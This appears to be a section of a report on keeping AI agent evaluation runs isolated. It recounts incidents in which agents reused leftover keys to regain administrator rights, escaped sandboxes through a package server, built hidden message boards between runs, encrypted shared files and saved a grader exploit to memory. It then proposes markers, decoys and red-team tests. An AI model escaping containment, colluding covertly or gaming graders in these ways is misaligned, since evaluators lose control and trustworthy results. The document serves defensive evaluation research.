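Starting each run on a fresh machine removes what earlier runs left on that machine, but not what they left elsewhere. In July 2026, resets wiped some agents' recent memory, but their messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package cache, and used them to regain administrator rights. After an incident, the evaluator should clear shared storage and replace any keys that agents could have reached.

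Memory that agents keep on purpose can also carry exploits from one run to another. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind agent that discovered the flaw in the grader saved it to its memory for future runs. A later run that started with this memory would have access to the exploit even if no other run was active.

Staggering launches reduces the number of runs that can be in contact at once. If 900 runs of one task start in three waves of 300, and each wave finishes before the next begins, a run overlaps with 299 others instead of 899. But staggering is of little use if later waves can still read messages from earlier ones. Agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July joined a board that others had started on 8 July. Before starting each new wave, the evaluator has to clear everything the earlier runs could have written to.

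### Why OpenAI's first repair failed

The repairs of 5 and 6 July, described earlier, were meant to address the break-in. OpenAI also restricted which requests agents could make to the new server, but it evidently still allowed requests that create folders, because agents used them to write messages on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues say that writing these messages required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

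The leaders of the response didn't know about the first message board, so they had no reason to check whether agents could start another. A simple test, creating a folder from one sandbox and trying to list it from another, would have shown that the agents could. Raftari argues that evaluations should resume only after a supervised attack on the repaired boundary confirms that it holds.

### What OpenAI changed after July

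From 20 July, OpenAI made much larger changes. It removed Artifactory from this research environment, required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outbound connections. In the longer term, it plans to put high-risk code behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. That code will be allowed to get internet content only through a caching service, and only if its work requires it.

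Virtual machines alone would not have kept the agents isolated. On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from the internet. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which could make connections that the sandbox could not.

The barriers have to be independent. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail about once in 10,000 times. But if half of each barrier's failures come from a server they share, both fail about once in 200 times. Raftari makes the same point about controls that depend on one service or credential.

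OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is setting up programs to regularly test whether the controls work, and building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once and to stop a run automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. The automatic stop addresses unanswered alerts, but in June the staff on call responded to an alert and let the run continue.

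Most of OpenAI's plan aims to keep agents away from the internet and other systems. Even with perfect outer barriers, two runs could still communicate if both can write to the same internal service. OpenAI says it will isolate, restrict or replace the services that remain, but doesn't say that each run will get its own copy. Its August report gives no results from attacks on the new barriers.

### What other evaluators do

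CAISI used to give agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install packages, according to Hamin and Edelman. After finding that agents looked up solutions online, CAISI decided in late 2025 to run coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests still allow package installation and access to a list of approved websites. CAISI set these rules before the OpenAI incidents, to stop agents from finding answers. But OpenAI's agents used package installation to leave messages for each other, so allowing it is safe only if runs can't change what other runs see.

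Since its own incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is giving its simulated hacking targets the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. These checks should help with isolation too, since agents with impossible tasks are the most likely to look for help.

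In 2026, agents in Anthropic and Google hacking evaluations could reach real systems even though they were supposed to be offline, according to Raftari. In Anthropic's case, a third-party test environment was misconfigured. An outside company, Irregular, ran Google's evaluation. Anthropic now validates environments before a test and uses classifiers that block suspicious commands, end the task and alert staff. Raftari doesn't describe contact between runs in either case, but both show that evaluators need to check that an environment is isolated, even when a specialist says it is.

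### Testing isolation with markers and decoys

A marker is a unique string planted in one place so that its appearance elsewhere shows information has moved between them. Testing agent runs with markers is a proposal, because nobody seems to have published such a test.

It makes sense to test isolation first with ordinary programs, which are cheap to run and do the same thing every time. A program in one sandbox writes a different marker in every place it can: files, folder names, requests for packages that don't exist, and web addresses. A program in a second sandbox then reads and lists everything it can reach. Each marker it finds shows which route between the sandboxes is open. The evaluator can repeat the test whenever the settings change.

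Evaluators can use markers to check whether agents in real evaluations obtain information from other runs. They put a different long, random string into each run's files, then search for it in the transcripts and submissions of all the other runs. If one run's marker appears in another, information has passed between them, but the evaluators must rule out a setup mistake, such as copying one run's files into another's folder, before attributing the leak to the agents.

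A marker is useful only if agents pass it on. In Vaid's first experiment, agents copied the idea of a cheat but wrote their own code, so a marker in a comment would have disappeared. The evaluator could instead attach the marker to something useful, such as a working tool that requires an arbitrary password. Agents may also encrypt what they share, as one did in July 2026 before splitting a private file into five parts. A plain text search would miss a marker in an encrypted file.

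Decoy credentials can reveal contact between runs without the evaluator having to search for it. They look like real passwords or access keys but have no legitimate use, so any attempt to log in with one raises an alarm. If each run contains a different decoy and the agent in run 212 uses the one from run 87, the evaluator learns of the contact while the runs are still active. Evaluators need to take some care with decoys in hacking tests, where using a password found on the target machine may be the intended solution. An agent that recognises a decoy may also conclude that it is being tested and behave differently.

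The hardest test of isolation is to tell agents to communicate. An evaluator can give a secret string to an agent in one run and ask an agent in another run to submit it, giving them plenty of time but no permitted channel. The evaluator should include some pairs with an open channel to confirm that the agents can do the task. Raftari lists routes that these red-team agents should try, including package managers, logging services, screenshot services and DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

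### What a negative result proves

If 60 pairs of red-team agents all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that such pairs succeed less than about 5% of the time. That is weak reassurance for a large evaluation. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, all 60 pairs would still fail 94% of the time, but 20,000 runs with one attempt each would produce about 20 successes. Even one success can affect other runs, because they may find the channel once it exists.

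If agents try hard to communicate and fail, that is still better evidence of isolation than finding no markers in ordinary runs, where perhaps no agent tried. Either result applies only to the models, budgets and settings tested. A stronger model may find a route that the red team missed, and OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

The search may be incomplete. Anthropic's company-wide review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions, but Raftari reports that it missed one incident, which the company found only when it examined sessions the review had left out. An evaluator can check for this by planting markers in known transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If it finds only 80 of 100 markers, its failure to find any incidents is much less convincing evidence that none occurred.

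### Supervision in exams

Exam authorities use similar precautions, and the Colombian exam room comparisons mentioned earlier give some evidence about whether they work. Most schools supervised their own students, while the central or regional government supervised two smaller groups of schools. In most cases, Romero and colleagues found less apparent copying under government supervision. They also found much less apparent copying in October, when only a third of students took the same subject in each session, than in May, when everyone did.

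Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. The exam authority was supposed to assign schools to the supervision groups at random, but the student counts make it doubtful that it did. Government-supervised schools used three versions of each test, and the researchers had data for only one, so each of these schools should have had about a third as many students in the data. For fifth graders in October, that would be about four per school, but the regionally supervised schools averaged 40. The extra versions could also have reduced copying by themselves. The students who sat the exam in May came from schools with a different academic year from those in October, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

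Making the correct answers different in each run is like giving students different versions of an exam, and staggering launches is like the October timetable. The Colombian results make it plausible that such precautions help, but they can't show how much each would reduce contact between agents. An evaluator could measure this by randomly assigning the precautions to groups of runs.

### What isolation costs

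Isolation can make a test less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because human attackers have it too, and CAISI accepts that some tasks may need full access to show the most a model can do. Restrictions can also lower scores in ways that are hard to interpret. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, which stores many benchmarks. Scale AI had caught models looking up answers, so much of the drop probably came from preventing cheating, but the models may also have lost material they were using legitimately.

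Tests of isolated agents also reveal little about how agents behave in groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. A developer who plans to deploy agents in teams needs to test those teams as well.

Virtual machines, separate storage and regular test attacks on the barriers all take money and staff time. An evaluator who can't use them everywhere could start with hacking tests and runs with very large budgets, where contact seems most likely. Freezing a shared cache and grading on a clean machine take little enough money and time to be practical for most evaluations.

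### Isolation or visibility

Paglieri and colleagues raise a different objection. The whistleblowers in their DeepMind study could expose the cheating only because they could see other agents' proofs. According to Clark, the researchers therefore favour open communication channels that both people and agents can audit. The Next Web writes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

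That is only partly right, because one agent discovered the exploit by itself but others learned it from the library, so fewer agents would probably have cheated without it. The audit also failed to protect the results. Nobody read the agents' complaints during the run, and Clark notes that the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. On the July 2026 message board, agents could also see one another's cheating, but none of them reported it to a human.

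An isolated agent can still report a broken task or a flaw in the grader without telling agents in other runs, if each run has a private channel to the evaluator. But isolated agents can't check each other's work, so the evaluator has to do that, for example by re-grading it strictly.

If the agents are supposed to work together, the evaluator can permit one audited channel and close the hidden ones. Each message would identify the run that sent it, and no agent could edit or delete it. A person or a monitor would read messages as they arrived and could pause the evaluation. A shared library would accept a submission only after it passed a strict grader. The evaluator would report the result as the team's score, since it wouldn't measure what one agent can do alone.

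Clark suggests giving agents shared channels because they otherwise tend to improvise their own. This might work, but OpenAI believes its agents' improvised channels developed from training with an official collaboration tool, so an official channel might not make agents less likely to use hidden ones. An evaluator could test this by giving an audited channel to randomly chosen groups of runs and counting the markers that still pass through other channels.
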